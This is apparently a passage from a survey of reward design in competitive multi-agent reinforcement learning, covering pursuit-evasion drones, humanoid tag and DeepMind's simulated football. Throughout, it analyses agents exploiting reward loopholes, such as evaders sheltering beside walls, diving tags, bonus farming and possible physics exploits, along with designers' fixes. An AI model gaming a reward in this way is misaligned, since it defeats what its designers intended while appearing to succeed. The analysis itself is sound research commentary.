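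The speed limits matter as much as the rewards. With three predators and three obstacles, Lowe and colleagues counted an average of 11.0 touches per game when the prey was 30% faster than the predators, and only 0.2 when it was twice as fast. In the slower game, no predator can outrun the prey alone, so they have a reason to surround it. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes the resulting training as a tug-of-war in which the predators learn to trap the prey together, and the prey then learns to dodge. When the prey is twice as fast, it can escape most traps, so the predators learn very little from the same reward.

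### Handicaps in Visual Hide and Seek

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) varied the hider's abilities. The hider saw only first-person images of an arena with obstacles and moved at 2 units a second. The seeker was a fixed program that moved at 1.5 units a second. The hider earned 0.001 for each step it survived and lost 1 when the seeker caught it, which ended the game.

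The researchers trained seven hiders under different conditions and tested each for 100 games of up to 1,000 steps. They then examined the *features* inside each trained network, meaning the intermediate quantities it computes from an image. They used a simple classifier to try to predict from these features whether the seeker was in view and whether the seeker could see the hider.

| Hider | Average steps survived | Games survived to the end | Detects seeker | Detects own visibility |
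|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 45% | 91% | 75% |
| Able to accelerate | 526 | 34% | 90% | 78% |
| Half speed | 73 | 1% | 84% | 81% |
| Seeker searches at random | 277 | 23% | 96% | 95% |
| Random search and changing maps | 291 | 18% | 96% | 95% |
| Bonus for being unseen | 236 | 19% | 96% | 95% |
| Bonus and able to accelerate | 406 | 33% | 78% | 63% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderately weak hider learns richer visual features, because a strong hider can simply run when the seeker comes close. A hider that is too weak fails to learn. The table supports a narrower claim. All three hiders that scored 95% on visibility moved at the ordinary speed. Two faced a less predictable game, and the third earned a reward that depended directly on visibility. Slowing the hider improved its features on one test and worsened them on the other.

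The handicaps clearly changed behaviour, though. The basic hider turned its back and ran. The half-speed hider spent more time behind obstacles, and the accelerating hider let the seeker approach before darting away. The hider with both the bonus and the extra speed followed the seeker from behind, where it could watch without being seen.

The bonus also changed the objective. It added 0.001 to the hider's reward for each step out of view and subtracted 0.001 for each step in view. A hider that survived in view therefore received no net reward per step, while one that survived unseen received 0.002. At ordinary speed, the hider with this bonus survived less than half as long as the basic one.

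### A robot dog that has to intercept

In *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (2023), Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to chase people and other robots using its own camera. At each step, the pursuer received a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the evader, and it earned a bonus for getting within about 0.9 metres.

One simulated evader earned a reward of twice its squared distance from the pursuer, on a plane with no edges. This would normally encourage it to run away forever, but the designers capped its speed at 2.5 metres a second and the pursuer's at 3. A pursuer that only trails behind would never catch an evader running straight at the same speed, but with this advantage it gains half a metre a second and can close a 6-metre gap in about ten seconds of a 20-second game.

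The robot will only trail the evader unless it heads for where the evader is going. Training directly from the camera's limited view failed, so Bajcsy and colleagues first trained a teacher policy that received the evader's future path. They then trained a student policy to imitate the teacher using only past observations. When the evader wove from side to side, a policy that reacted only to its present position trailed behind. The student cut across the evader's path and needed about a quarter as much time.

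The student learned poorly from training against a mathematically optimal evader, because the teacher's responses to that evader depended on perfect knowledge of both positions, which the student lacked. Students performed better when they had trained against evaders that moved randomly or had learned imperfect strategies. The student trained on random movement tripled its capture rate against an unfamiliar evader after five minutes of further data. For the real robot, the researchers describe individual chases but give no success rate. The robot turned to look for a person it couldn't see and ran to intercept one it could. In one chase, the person escaped by staying outside the camera's view.

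### Drones that hide beside walls

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone carrying a net to catch another drone. The pursuer received a reward of 10 for a catch, and the evader received a penalty of 10 for being caught. Either drone received a penalty of 30 if it crashed or left the arena.

The evader learned to fly close to the walls. Under these rewards, if a lunge must end in either a catch or a crash, the pursuer should attempt it only when the chance of crashing is below one in four, and many lunges beside a wall are riskier than that. The tactic exploits a gap in the rules, since an intruder in open air would have no wall to shelter beside.

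Gavin and colleagues added a buffer zone along the walls and penalised only the evader for entering it. In their large arena, which measured 40 by 40 by 14 metres, the zone left the evader a central space of 20 by 20 by 4 metres, about 7% of the volume. This closes the loophole but makes the evader much easier to catch than it would be in open sky. They also gave neither drone a reward when the other crashed, so that the drones would learn to chase and dodge instead of forcing crashes.

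The evader learned dives, sharp turns and sudden stops followed by feints. The pursuer learned to tilt by more than 45 degrees to bring its net around, and to catch the evader with either side of the net. The table shows the share of games that ended in a catch, based on 10,000 10-second games in the large arena for each pairing.

| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Evader programmed to move away | Learned evader |
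|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at the target | 100% | 16% | 25% |
| Uses a missile-guidance rule | 98% | 69% | 49% |
| Learned | 21% | 34% | 67% |

The learned pursuer performed best against the opponent it had trained with and worst against one that stayed still. It had rarely faced a stationary target, and without memory it couldn't distinguish a target that had paused from one that would stay put. In a smaller arena, where evaders had less room to flee, its catch rate against a hovering target was 91%. A real pursuer then caught a simulated evader seven times in 28 seconds of flight.

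A follow-up with several pursuers, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the buffer zone, rewarded every pursuer for a catch, and rewarded the evader for each step it survived. The pursuers learned to spread out slowly when collisions between them carried only mild penalties, so the designers ended the game whenever two pursuers collided.

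### Discouraging a head-on catch

A drone can also catch its target by ramming it. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, defined a catch as coming within 10 centimetres in simulation, and reduced the reward when the two drones closed too fast:

reward = 10 × e^(−3 × (closing speed − 1.5))

for closing speeds above 1.5 metres a second. A catch at 2 metres a second earns only 2.2. In 24 recorded catches by real drones, the median closing speed was 0.73 metres a second and the highest was 1.68, although the pursuers flew much faster than that during the chase.

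The evader received a reward of 0.025 for each step it survived, regardless of its distance from the pursuer. The reward function penalized each drone only for its own exits from the arena. When one drone left, the game ended, but the learning algorithm credited the other with an estimate of its future reward, as if play had continued. An evader about to be caught therefore gained little by luring the pursuer out, because its estimated future reward was already low.

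The policies trained against a pool of past opponents and practiced more against the difficult ones. In simulation against policies from other training methods, the lower of their win rates as pursuer and evader averaged 0.59, compared with 0.27 for policies trained only against the latest opponent. The pursuer still caught hovering evaders less often. Hovering, circling and figure-eight evaders shared one difficulty score, so success against the moving ones reduced practice against the hovering one. Giving hovering its own score fixed this.

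Sánchez Roncero and colleagues made 42 flights with two real drones. The pursuer from the prioritised pool caught its target in 27 of 31 flights, including all ten against hovering or circling evaders. Against evaders from a pool without prioritisation, it succeeded in only two of five flights and left the arena twice. The evader from the prioritised pool escaped in eight of its 11 flights against other pursuers.

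Success rates like these mean little without a description of the evader. *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported a 100% capture rate in simulated settings its pursuers had not trained in. But according to Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, its evader did not learn. In its real flights, the evader was virtual and the pursuers flew at no more than 1 metre a second.

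### Escaping into a blind spot

In Tang, Chen and colleagues' *AgilePE* (2026), the pursuing drone has to keep the evader inside a cone in front of it. The reward uses an adjusted distance:

- the true distance, if the evader is inside the cone
- a fixed maximum distance, if it is outside

The pursuer scores better as this number falls, and the evader scores better as it rises. An evader half a metre behind the pursuer therefore scores as well as one at the far end of the arena.

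Evaders learned to exploit the pursuer's limited field of view. Against a programmed pursuer, one evader dashed past, slowed down until the pursuer began to turn, and then circled to stay behind it. On real drones, evaders flanked the pursuer in the same way and also darted left and right until it lost them. Tang and colleagues present these flights as examples and give no success rate for them. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so software, not a camera, restricted the pursuer's view to a cone. The same manoeuvres would be less useful against a pursuer with a wider view.

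The pursuer learned to shadow an evader that spun rapidly, keeping its distance and making small turns to hold the evader in view. This is a good solution under the reward, which gives no bonus for a catch and penalises flying too close, but it would be a failure for a drone that had to catch its target with a net.

### Humanoid tag

In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) had two simulated Unitree G1 humanoids play tag. For each tag, the pursuer gains 5 points of reward and the evader loses 5. A robot that falls or leaves the arena loses 10. There is also a reward of about 0.001 per metre for changes in distance.

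Pursuing was much easier than evading, so after several hundred rounds the pursuer won consistently and the evader had little to learn from. Hogg and colleagues then made the learner play evader more often whenever evaders won less than half their games. The robots went on to lunge, dodge and dive. Their overall rating levelled off early, but later pursuers and evaders still found ways to beat older opponents.

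The definition of a tag probably encourages the diving. The game ends once the robots are within half a metre of each other horizontally, even if they do not touch, so a pursuer that throws itself forward can win before the simulator counts it as fallen. If a dive always ends in either a tag or a fall, it is better than giving up without penalty when it succeeds more than two times in three. Diving would be much less attractive if a tag required touching the opponent with a hand and play continued until the pursuer had recovered its balance.

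Some of the robots' strange movements may also exploit flaws in the simulated physics. Hogg and colleagues say they have not yet separated exploits of the contact model from clumsy play. They trained with only one random seed and have not tried the policies on real robots, which would have to survive high-speed collisions and repeated falls.

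## Two-a-side football in simulation

In two-a-side football, a player has to deal with opponents, as in tag, but it also has to get a ball into a goal and has a teammate who can help or get in the way. DeepMind published two studies of this game, in 2019 and 2021. In both, the researchers wanted players to learn passing and positioning without being rewarded for either. Goals alone were too rare to learn from, so the researchers also rewarded speed, and then had to make sure players did not pursue speed instead of goals.

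### Players that pass through one another

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) built the game for *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* in MuJoCo. Each player has a very simple body, a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate forwards or backwards, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning hard enough for an arm to hit the ball. Players choose an action every 0.05 seconds, and a match ends when either team scores or after 45 seconds (900 steps).

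Liu and colleagues switched off contact between players, so players can pass through each other but not through the ball or the pitch. This makes fouls impossible, so the designers didn't need to write rules for them. Liu and colleagues add that it made matches more dynamic. But a defender cannot block an attacker's path, and an attacker cannot shield the ball with its body, so players can defend only by reaching the ball.

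When the ball leaves the pitch, the simulator puts it back a small random distance towards the centre, with no penalty or free throw for either team. A defender under pressure near the touchline can therefore kick the ball out and lose very little, whereas in ordinary football the opponents would get it. Liu and colleagues don't report any team that did this regularly.

Besides a reward for scoring and a penalty for conceding, each player receives two bonuses at every step:

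- its own speed towards the ball, with movement away from the ball counting as zero
- the ball's speed towards the centre of the opponents' goal

Neither bonus depends on where the teammate is. A player can collect the first one repeatedly by moving back and forth. Both teammates receive it, so it draws them to the same place.

### Letting match results set the weights

Instead of choosing the size of each bonus, Liu and colleagues let it evolve. Every agent maximises the expected value of

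Σⱼ αⱼ (rⱼ,₀ + γⱼ rⱼ,₁ + γⱼ² rⱼ,₂ + …)

where j runs over the four rewards, αⱼ is the weight of reward j and γⱼ is its own discount factor. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one discount factor for everything. Separate ones let an agent plan far ahead for goals while treating the bonuses as short-term guidance.

The difference is large. A goal 20 seconds away is 400 steps away, and counts for 0.67 of an immediate goal if γ is 0.999 but only 0.018 if γ is 0.99. For a bonus, a shorter horizon has the useful side effect of limiting how much there is to farm. A steady bonus of 1 per step over a full match is worth about 594 at the start with a discount factor of 0.999, and about 100 with 0.99. (These discount factors are illustrations, not the ones that evolved.)

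Liu and colleagues trained 32 agents at once and drew four at random for each match, so each agent played with and against many others. Each agent had an *Elo rating*, a number calculated from match results, as in chess, and used to predict win rates. An agent became eligible for replacement after learning from 2 billion frames of play, and again after every further 400 million. The program then compared it with another randomly chosen agent. If its predicted win rate against that agent was below 47%, which corresponds to a rating about 21 points lower, it copied the other agent's networks. It also had a one-in-two chance of copying each of the other agent's settings, including the reward weights and discount factors. Each setting then had a one-in-ten chance of a random change on the order of 20%.

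Training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns to collect the rewards set by its current reward weights, and it will farm a bonus if those weights make farming worthwhile. In the outer loop, only match results count, so an agent that farms will tend to lose matches and be overwritten. This protection is incomplete because ratings are relative. If all 32 agents farmed the same bonus to the same extent, none would fall behind, so selection can only work against farming if at least one agent's weights happen to produce better football.

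During training, the bonus for running to the ball quickly lost importance relative to the other rewards, and its discount factor fell, so agents pursued it only over short periods. The discount factors for goals and for the ball's speed towards goal rose. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero, then recovered late in training. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents learning to score first and to defend later, which makes sense because teams have little to defend against until their opponents can attack.

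The sumo wrestlers' bonus, by contrast, had faded out on a fixed schedule. *KlaskTron* (2026), a platform for training agents to play a physical table game, also uses bonuses that decay over time, explicitly to prevent reward hacking. A schedule guarantees that the bonus will disappear, but the designer has to guess when the agents can do without it. With evolution, the designer doesn't have to guess but must train a whole population, and the bonus may never disappear, because it survives for as long as the agents that keep it go on winning.

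### From chasing the ball to passing it

Early in training, players ran at the ball as fast as they could, and teammates crowded around it. Later they ran at it less directly and spent more time at least 5 metres apart. Passes overall did not become more common relative to interceptions, but passes of more than 10 metres increased sharply, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance. Videos show players crossing the ball from the sideline to a teammate in the centre, who often turns to meet it before it arrives.

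A count of passes is weak evidence of teamwork, because Liu and colleagues counted any two successive kicks by teammates as a pass, even if the first player wasn't aiming at the second. They therefore set up a *probe task*, a staged situation in which passing is clearly a good idea. One player has the ball, both opponents stand in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and a teammate waits on the left or the right. Using two snapshots of the same agent, they ran 100 episodes for each teammate position and counted what happened in the first five seconds.

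After 5 billion training steps, the players completed no passes and the opponents made 100 interceptions when the teammate was on one side. With the teammate on the other side, there were 31 passes and 90 interceptions. At that stage the player with the ball tried to dribble through by itself wherever its teammate stood, so the 31 passes may have been largely accidental. After 80 billion steps, there were 76 passes and 24 interceptions with the teammate on the first side, and 56 passes and 27 interceptions with the teammate on the second. In one episode the teammate passed the ball straight back, which human players call a one-two.

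This is good evidence that the later agent took its teammate's position into account. It comes from a single agent, though, and the gap between 76 and 56 suggests the agent was still better at passing to one side than the other.

The other statistics are harder to interpret. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* trained teams for the same game in under 40 million steps, compared with 40 to 80 billion, by moving from an empty pitch to one-on-one and then two-on-two. At each stage, the opponents were fixed policies from the previous stage. In the last stage, the teams faced two players that had each learned to play alone and could not see their teammate, so coordination was an obvious way to beat them.

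These teams also learned to pass. Contrary to what the 2019 results would suggest, teams that spread out more did not pass more, and after an early dip, speed towards the ball rose along with passing. So neither spreading out nor chasing the ball less is a reliable sign of teamwork. The paper acknowledges that its teams coordinated less clearly than those of Liu and colleagues, which is a reason for caution about the thousandfold reduction in training.

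### Teaching a humanoid to play

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, which also appeared in *Science Robotics* in 2022, gives the players human-shaped bodies with 56 controlled joints. Every 30 milliseconds, the policy sets a target position for each joint, and simulated motors with realistic strength limits move the joint toward it. Players can move only by pushing against the pitch, whereas the hide-and-seek agents could surf on boxes because they could propel themselves without touching the floor. The simulation includes physical contact between players.

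DeepMind's researchers trained the players in three stages.

In the first stage, the players learned to move like people. The researchers licensed about 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings of footballers acting out scenes from matches, and cut them into 1,245 snippets of 4 to 8 seconds. They trained a separate policy to imitate each snippet, then recorded these policies with random noise added to their actions, so that the recordings included recoveries from small errors. They used these recordings to train a single network, the *motor module*. It receives the current state of the body and a *motor intention*, a list of 60 numbers that represents the next short stretch of movement, and produces commands for all 56 joints. The researchers then froze the module, and after that a player chose only intentions, much as the boxing robots chose only codes.

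In the second stage, players practised four drills alone: following a moving target, dribbling the ball along with a moving target, shooting with no more than three touches, and kicking the ball to a distant point within two to six seconds. Each drill had its own population of agents, its own bonuses and up to 5 billion steps of training. For each drill, the researchers then trained another network to imitate the best agent without seeing the target. This network, called a *drill prior*, dribbles or kicks in a general way without aiming for a particular target.

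The third stage was the full game, with a population of 16 agents. Each team consisted of two copies of one agent, unlike in 2019, when teammates were usually different agents. Match results again decided which agents to copy, this time through Nash averaging, a way of scoring agents that is not distorted by near-identical opponents. The objective was

J(θ) − λ · E[ Σₜ D( π(·|hₜ) ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄ ) ]

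J(θ) is the weighted sum of goals, goals conceded and the two speed bonuses, much as before, for a policy with network parameters θ. The remaining term penalises movement that none of the drills would produce. The policy's distribution over motor intentions is π, given the history hₜ of what the player has observed and done. The four drill priors are μ₁ to μ₄, and β₁ to β₄, which add up to 1, are their shares in a mixture. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are the same. The penalty's weight is λ, which evolution adjusted along with the β values, reward weights and discount factors.

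Comparing the player with a mixture, instead of with each drill separately, matters because no player can shoot and dribble at the same moment. The divergence from a mixture is never more than

the smallest of D(π ‖ μᵢ) − ln βᵢ over the four drills

If the four drill priors are weighted equally, a player that moves exactly as in one drill incurs a penalty of at most ln 4, or about 1.39, per step, however much its movement differs from the other three. It can switch to another drill a moment later. The researchers checked for such switching over an hour of play. Players usually moved most like the prior for following a target. As they prepared to kick, they moved less like that prior and more like the shooting, kicking and dribbling priors, and afterwards they returned to it.

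### How imitation limits exploits

Unlike the drill priors, the motor module is a hard limit on a player, which has no other means of moving its joints. The module was trained on the movements of footballers running, turning, tackling and getting up again, so it tends to turn any intention into a similar movement. A player might have gained by shaking a limb at every step, or by wedging itself into an opponent until the physics engine threw them apart, but it would have trouble finding an intention that produced either movement.

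This probably rules out many physics exploits, and the researchers mention none, but they didn't look for them systematically. The protection is also incomplete. The motion-capture data didn't include the ball, so the module doesn't limit how a player handles it. Players also get tangled together in ways that the recordings never contained, and a neural network can behave oddly in situations unlike its training data.

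The priors are only a soft limit. A player can depart from them if the extra reward exceeds the penalty, and the size of the penalty also evolves during training. If an exploit won matches, agents with a smaller λ would use it more freely, win more often and be copied. The priors steer players towards human football early in training, before they have learned anything better, but can't be relied on to prevent an exploit that wins matches.

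Both limits also exclude good ideas that no human footballer has. This was acceptable for a project aimed at natural movement, but it means the players' human-like style comes more from the training data than from discovery.

### Six weeks of matches

The players trained on full matches for 80 billion steps, or about 76 years of play at 30 milliseconds a step. This took six weeks. Halfway through, the researchers started a new generation of players and added the best player from the first generation to the priors.

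The basics came quickly. After six hours players got up from 80% of their falls, and running speed and possession rose throughout the first day. Teamwork got worse over the same period. The researchers measured it with a statistic they call *division of labour*:

1 − (share of time with both teammates within 2 metres of the ball) / (share of time with at least one of them there)

At first, teammates increasingly crowded around the ball. After about a day of training, or 1.5 billion steps, they began to spread out. By the end, when a team had a player near the ball, the second player was there too less than 15% of the time, and had often turned and headed upfield instead. By then, 6% of all touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40% of those passes travelled more than 10 metres.

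The reward bonuses encouraged some of this behaviour, so it is less spontaneous than it looks. Only the teammate closer to the ball earned the bonus for chasing it, and long kicks upfield earned the ball-speed bonus whether or not anyone was waiting for them. The rolling players of 2019 are more striking in one respect, because they spread out even though both teammates received the bonus for chasing the ball.

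The receiver's position is better evidence. The researchers borrowed *off-ball scoring opportunity*, a measure from professional football analysis that estimates how likely a player without the ball is to receive a pass and score. It multiplies the chance that the ball goes to a given spot, the chance that the player controls it there and the chance of scoring from that spot. The measure rose during training, although no reward directly encouraged it. The researchers attribute the rise to the pressure to win, which seems right.

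### Counterfactual policy divergence

Another way to look for teamwork is to measure how much a player's behaviour depends on each object around it. Liu and colleagues introduced a test for this in 2019 called *counterfactual policy divergence*. The test moves one object in a game situation, such as the teammate, to a random place, leaves everything else as it was, and measures how much the player's distribution over actions changes. The measure is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over many situations and new positions.

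Suppose a player with the ball kicks left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. The divergence is 0 if moving its teammate leaves these probabilities unchanged, about 0.31 if they shift to 0.6 and 0.4, and about 1.76 if they swap to 0.1 and 0.9.

The table shows how this and the other measures of coordination changed for the humanoids.

| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
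|---|---|---|
| Influence of the ball compared with the teammate | 40 times as much | Less than 5 times |
| Influence of the ball compared with either opponent | 700 times as much | Less than 10 times |
| Kicks towards the teammate's side in a probe task | Below 50% | 60% |
| Correlation between expected goals and the ball going to the teammate's side | Negative | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Share of passes longer than 10 metres | Below 20% | About 40% |

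The early influence figures come from about five hours into training, when each player was in effect playing alone with the ball. The rolling players had followed the same sequence. The ball strongly affected their behaviour from the start, and other players began to affect it more after about 5 billion steps, when the teams were starting to spread out.

High divergence shows that a player reacts to its teammate, but not that it cooperates. A player that only keeps out of its teammate's way would also score highly. The test is also harder to interpret when a policy has memory, because it may have stored the teammate's position from just before the sudden change. In 2019 Liu and colleagues therefore ran the test only on a policy without memory. For the humanoids, the researchers applied it only to the first step of a match, when the policy's memory was still empty.

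The probe task tests passing more directly, and its result is more modest. As in 2019, a player has the ball deep in its own half, two opponents stand in the centre and a teammate waits on one wing. The trained humanoids kicked the ball to the teammate's side 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random kicks. The researchers scored an episode as one half if a defender reached the ball first or the kick went backwards. This pulls the average towards 50%, so the true preference is somewhat stronger, but the players were still far from passing whenever they should have.

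Early in training the score was below 50%, meaning players tended to kick the ball away from their teammate. The researchers suggest that teammates were avoiding each other because, at that stage, they mostly got in each other's way.

The speed bonuses remained important. In one sequence of play that the researchers examined closely, the bonus for running to the ball made up most of the player's expected reward at nearly every moment. The bonus for the ball's speed towards goal became significant around a long kick, and the reward for goals around a shot. Six weeks of evolution had produced reward weights under which chasing the bonuses and winning matches mostly required the same behaviour, but it had not closed the reward gap.

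### What happened without each part

The researchers repeated the training with parts removed or added to find out what each part contributed. They trained three populations of 16 agents under each scheme and tested them against the same 13 fixed opponents. All schemes used the motor module.

| Training scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| Drill priors and speed bonuses | The best players, with similar strength in all three runs |
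| Drill priors, rewards for goals only | Very weak. Players scored goals but moved slowly and stayed down after a fall |
| Speed bonuses, no drill priors | Weak. Players rolled along the floor in two runs, and fell on the ball and hit it with their hands in the third |
| Drill priors, speed bonuses and two teamwork bonuses | Good, but weaker than without the teamwork bonuses |

The researchers call rolling a poor local optimum. A player can earn the bonus for speed towards the ball while lying down, but a player that runs earns more of it and also wins more matches. Rolling is therefore not a case of specification gaming, since it served neither the literal reward nor the designers' purpose especially well. It is easier to learn than running, and once a player rolls well, any small change towards standing up makes it slower and more likely to fall.

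Similarly, some players handled the ball, which was legal, but they were weaker than those that used their feet. The motor module may have made this technique easier to discover. About 100 of the 1,245 motion-capture snippets involved contact with the ground, including goalkeepers diving for the ball. The researchers had kept these snippets so that players could learn to get up, but outfield players could apparently use the same movements to handle the ball.

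A rule against handball would have stopped the third population from hitting the ball with its hands, but it would not have taught the other two to run. The drill priors dealt with both problems without anyone having to foresee them. Demonstrations can convey conventions that designers would not think to write down, such as staying on one's feet while playing football.

The teamwork bonuses had the least expected result. One rewarded a player for kicking the ball towards its teammate, and the other rewarded the team for spreading out to control more of the pitch. Players trained with them ran, got up and controlled the ball about as well as the standard players, but the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average, and their teams won less often. Rewarding passes apparently made players pass when they should have gone forward.

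Bonuses for apparent teamwork produced a worse team than a reward for winning did. The researchers' second explanation is that evolution could not tune so many weights with only 16 agents. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. If the population was too small, a larger one should learn to reduce the bonuses until they do no harm, but nobody has reported that test for these players.

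### Rules the simulators left out

Both simulators enforce only a small part of the laws of football, and they handle the missing parts differently.

| Situation | Rolling players (2019) | Humanoids (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Running into an opponent | Impossible, because players pass through each other | Possible and never a foul |
| Using the hands | The body kicks with its arms | Legal for every player |
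| Ball crosses the edge of the pitch | Automatic throw-in towards the centre, with no penalty | Impossible, because the ball bounces back |
| After a goal | The match ends | Everyone restarts in a random position |

The ball bounces off an invisible wall along the touchlines and goal lines, but the humanoid players can run through this wall as far as a barrier beyond it. An attacker can therefore play the ball against the wall, run round a defender and collect the rebound. The researchers anticipated this tactic and accepted it. They say that leaving out rules keeps play continuous, which helps learning, and means that the physics determines which strategies work.

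The absence of fouls may be more serious, because a defender can stop a shot by knocking the attacker over. The researchers describe players jostling and fighting for the ball and becoming hard to push over, but they don't say how often players knocked opponents down on purpose. Their statistics include falls but not their causes, so readers could mistake frequent fouling for strong tackling.

Several incidental features of the set-up made fouling less attractive. A tackler is likely to fall too and lose time getting up. Trained players recover quickly, so knocking one over removes it from play only briefly. The drills contained no opponents, so none of the priors encourages tackling. A longer match or a slower recovery could change whether fouling is worthwhile.

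The researchers left out all the missing rules deliberately and never presented the result as complete football. The omissions would become a problem if someone used the trained players as a model for a refereed game, where rebounds off the touchline would stop working and handling would concede free kicks. The players would have no experience of avoiding either. The paper names penalties, throw-ins and a goalkeeper as natural additions.

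Other simulators make up for missing rules by adding unphysical ones. In RoboCup's 3D simulation league, a player can keep opponents from approaching while it passes. This protects passing more reliably than a penalty would, but it teaches players to rely on a protection that doesn't exist on a real pitch.

### Later simulations

Much of the later work develops the idea that human movement should come from data and rewards should stay simple. *SMPLOlympics* (2024) offers a collection of simulated sports for humanoids, including one-a-side and two-a-side football. It reports that strong priors learned from human motion, together with simple rewards, can produce human-like play. The rolling footballers suggest that this works only if the priors cover the skills of the sport as well as the movements of the body.

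*PhysicsFC* (2025) trains a simulated footballer that a user steers, so the footballer learns physical skills and the user supplies the tactics. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) uses motion priors to train a single policy for several football skills. *SkillX* (2026) also trains one policy for several skills, with a command to select which one it uses. It tests a humanoid on trapping (stopping an incoming ball), dribbling and shooting, and then on tasks that combine them. A player needs trapping to receive a pass, but none of DeepMind's four drills covered it. The tests run without domain randomisation, so they measure skill under ideal simulated conditions.

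It is easier to see what a player is doing when it follows an explicit command than when it uses a mixture of priors, but something has to choose the command. In DeepMind's players, the same policy chose what to do and carried it out, so a change in tactics could also change how a player ran and kicked.

Other competitive football projects use different teams. *HARL-A* (2025) pits a four-legged robot against a wheeled one. Each first learns to drive the ball on an empty pitch, with rewards based on distance, and then plays against the other, with rewards for scoring and penalties for losing. Neither policy can control the other's body, so ordinary self-play is impossible and the two robots take turns learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) simulates teams of four NAO humanoids, a small robot common in research,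 and compares four learning methods by their long-term average reward over at least 50 matches. A team that repeatedly collects a bonus can have a higher average reward than a team that wins, which is why both DeepMind studies ranked their agents by match results.

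## Team rewards, idle teammates and collusion

When a team scores, the designer can reward the player who scored, the whole team, or some mixture of the two. The choice matters because each agent learns only from its own reward.

### Paying the scorer or the team

Suppose player A has the ball and a defender in front of it. A can shoot, with a 20% chance of scoring, or pass to its unmarked teammate B. The pass arrives 80% of the time and B then scores half the time, so passing leads to a goal 40% of the time. The table shows the expected rewards if a goal is worth 1.

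| A's choice | Chance of a goal | Scorer's reward: A gets | Scorer's reward: B gets | Team reward: each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Pass | 40% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If only the scorer is rewarded, A expects to earn more by shooting, which halves the team's chance of a goal. Under a team reward, A expects to earn more by passing. A designer can also pay both players 1 for every goal and give the scorer an extra b. A then expects 0.2(1 + b) from shooting and 0.4 from passing, so it still passes as long as b is below 1. But if passing is only slightly better, for example a 22% chance of a goal instead of 20%, b has to stay below 0.1.

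Under a team reward, B gets the same reward for a goal whether it helps A or stands idle, but it still gains from helping if that makes a goal more likely. Suppose a goal is worth one point to each player, and B can raise the chance of scoring from 40% to 44% by running into space. The run then raises B's expected reward by 0.04. Standing still can be the better policy when running carries a penalty and the players split the reward. With a penalty of 0.03, the run is worth making if each player gets the full point, but not if each gets half a point, because B then gains only 0.02 before the penalty. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a report on the field's open problems, says that dividing a reward equally seldom makes sense.

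### How a partner becomes idle

Even an undivided team reward is hard to learn from, because agents can't tell from a goal who contributed to it. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. In the example, A needs about 40 attempts of each kind to distinguish 20% from 40% by two standard errors. B needs about 1,200 of each to distinguish 40% from 44%, and A's play keeps changing in the meantime.

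Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a further difficulty, which they call the "lazy agent" problem. Once one player is competent, its partner's exploration mostly lowers the team's reward. Say A scores from 40% of its shots, while B, still a beginner, scores from 5%. Every shot that B takes in A's place lowers the team's expected score by 0.35 goals, so B learns to stop shooting. It then gets no practice and never becomes as good as A, though it could have.

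Sunehag and colleagues offer football as an illustration of this, without measuring it. Their own experiments used pairs of agents in small two-dimensional mazes. When a single learner controlled both agents, it settled on inefficient policies in which one agent was active and the other idle. Their remedy was to have each agent estimate its own part of the team's future reward:

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

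Here h is what an agent has observed so far and a is its action. Training adjusts both parts until their sum matches the team's results, and afterwards each agent acts on its own part. This method worked much better than central control or fully independent learning, especially when the agents also shared network weights. But a sum cannot represent the fact that a pass is good only if the teammate is running to meet it.

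*Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) estimates whether each agent's observations have a causal link to the team's reward, and penalises agents for which it finds none.

### Half-field football

Sunehag and colleagues credit their football example to Hausknecht (2016), whose *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments in half-field offense, a cut-down version of RoboCup's two-dimensional simulator. Players in it issue commands such as dash or kick and have no limbs to coordinate.

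In the easiest task, two attackers had to score on an empty goal, which one attacker could do alone. When a single network controlled both attackers, it used only one of them. Hausknecht then gave each attacker its own network and let the two share either some of their layers or a store of experience. Sharing helped both attackers learn, and sharing experience left the smallest gap between them, probably because the weaker attacker could learn from its partner's goals before scoring any of its own.

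Against a goalkeeper, attackers that shared layers or experience scored reasonably often, but each attacked alone and they didn't learn to pass or cross. Hausknecht's presentation gives the reward for one attacker, with 5 points for a goal and smaller amounts for approaching the ball and moving it towards the goal, but doesn't specify how the reward was split between two. The attackers may not have passed because the reward went to the scorer, as in the example above, or because neither ever found a good pass.

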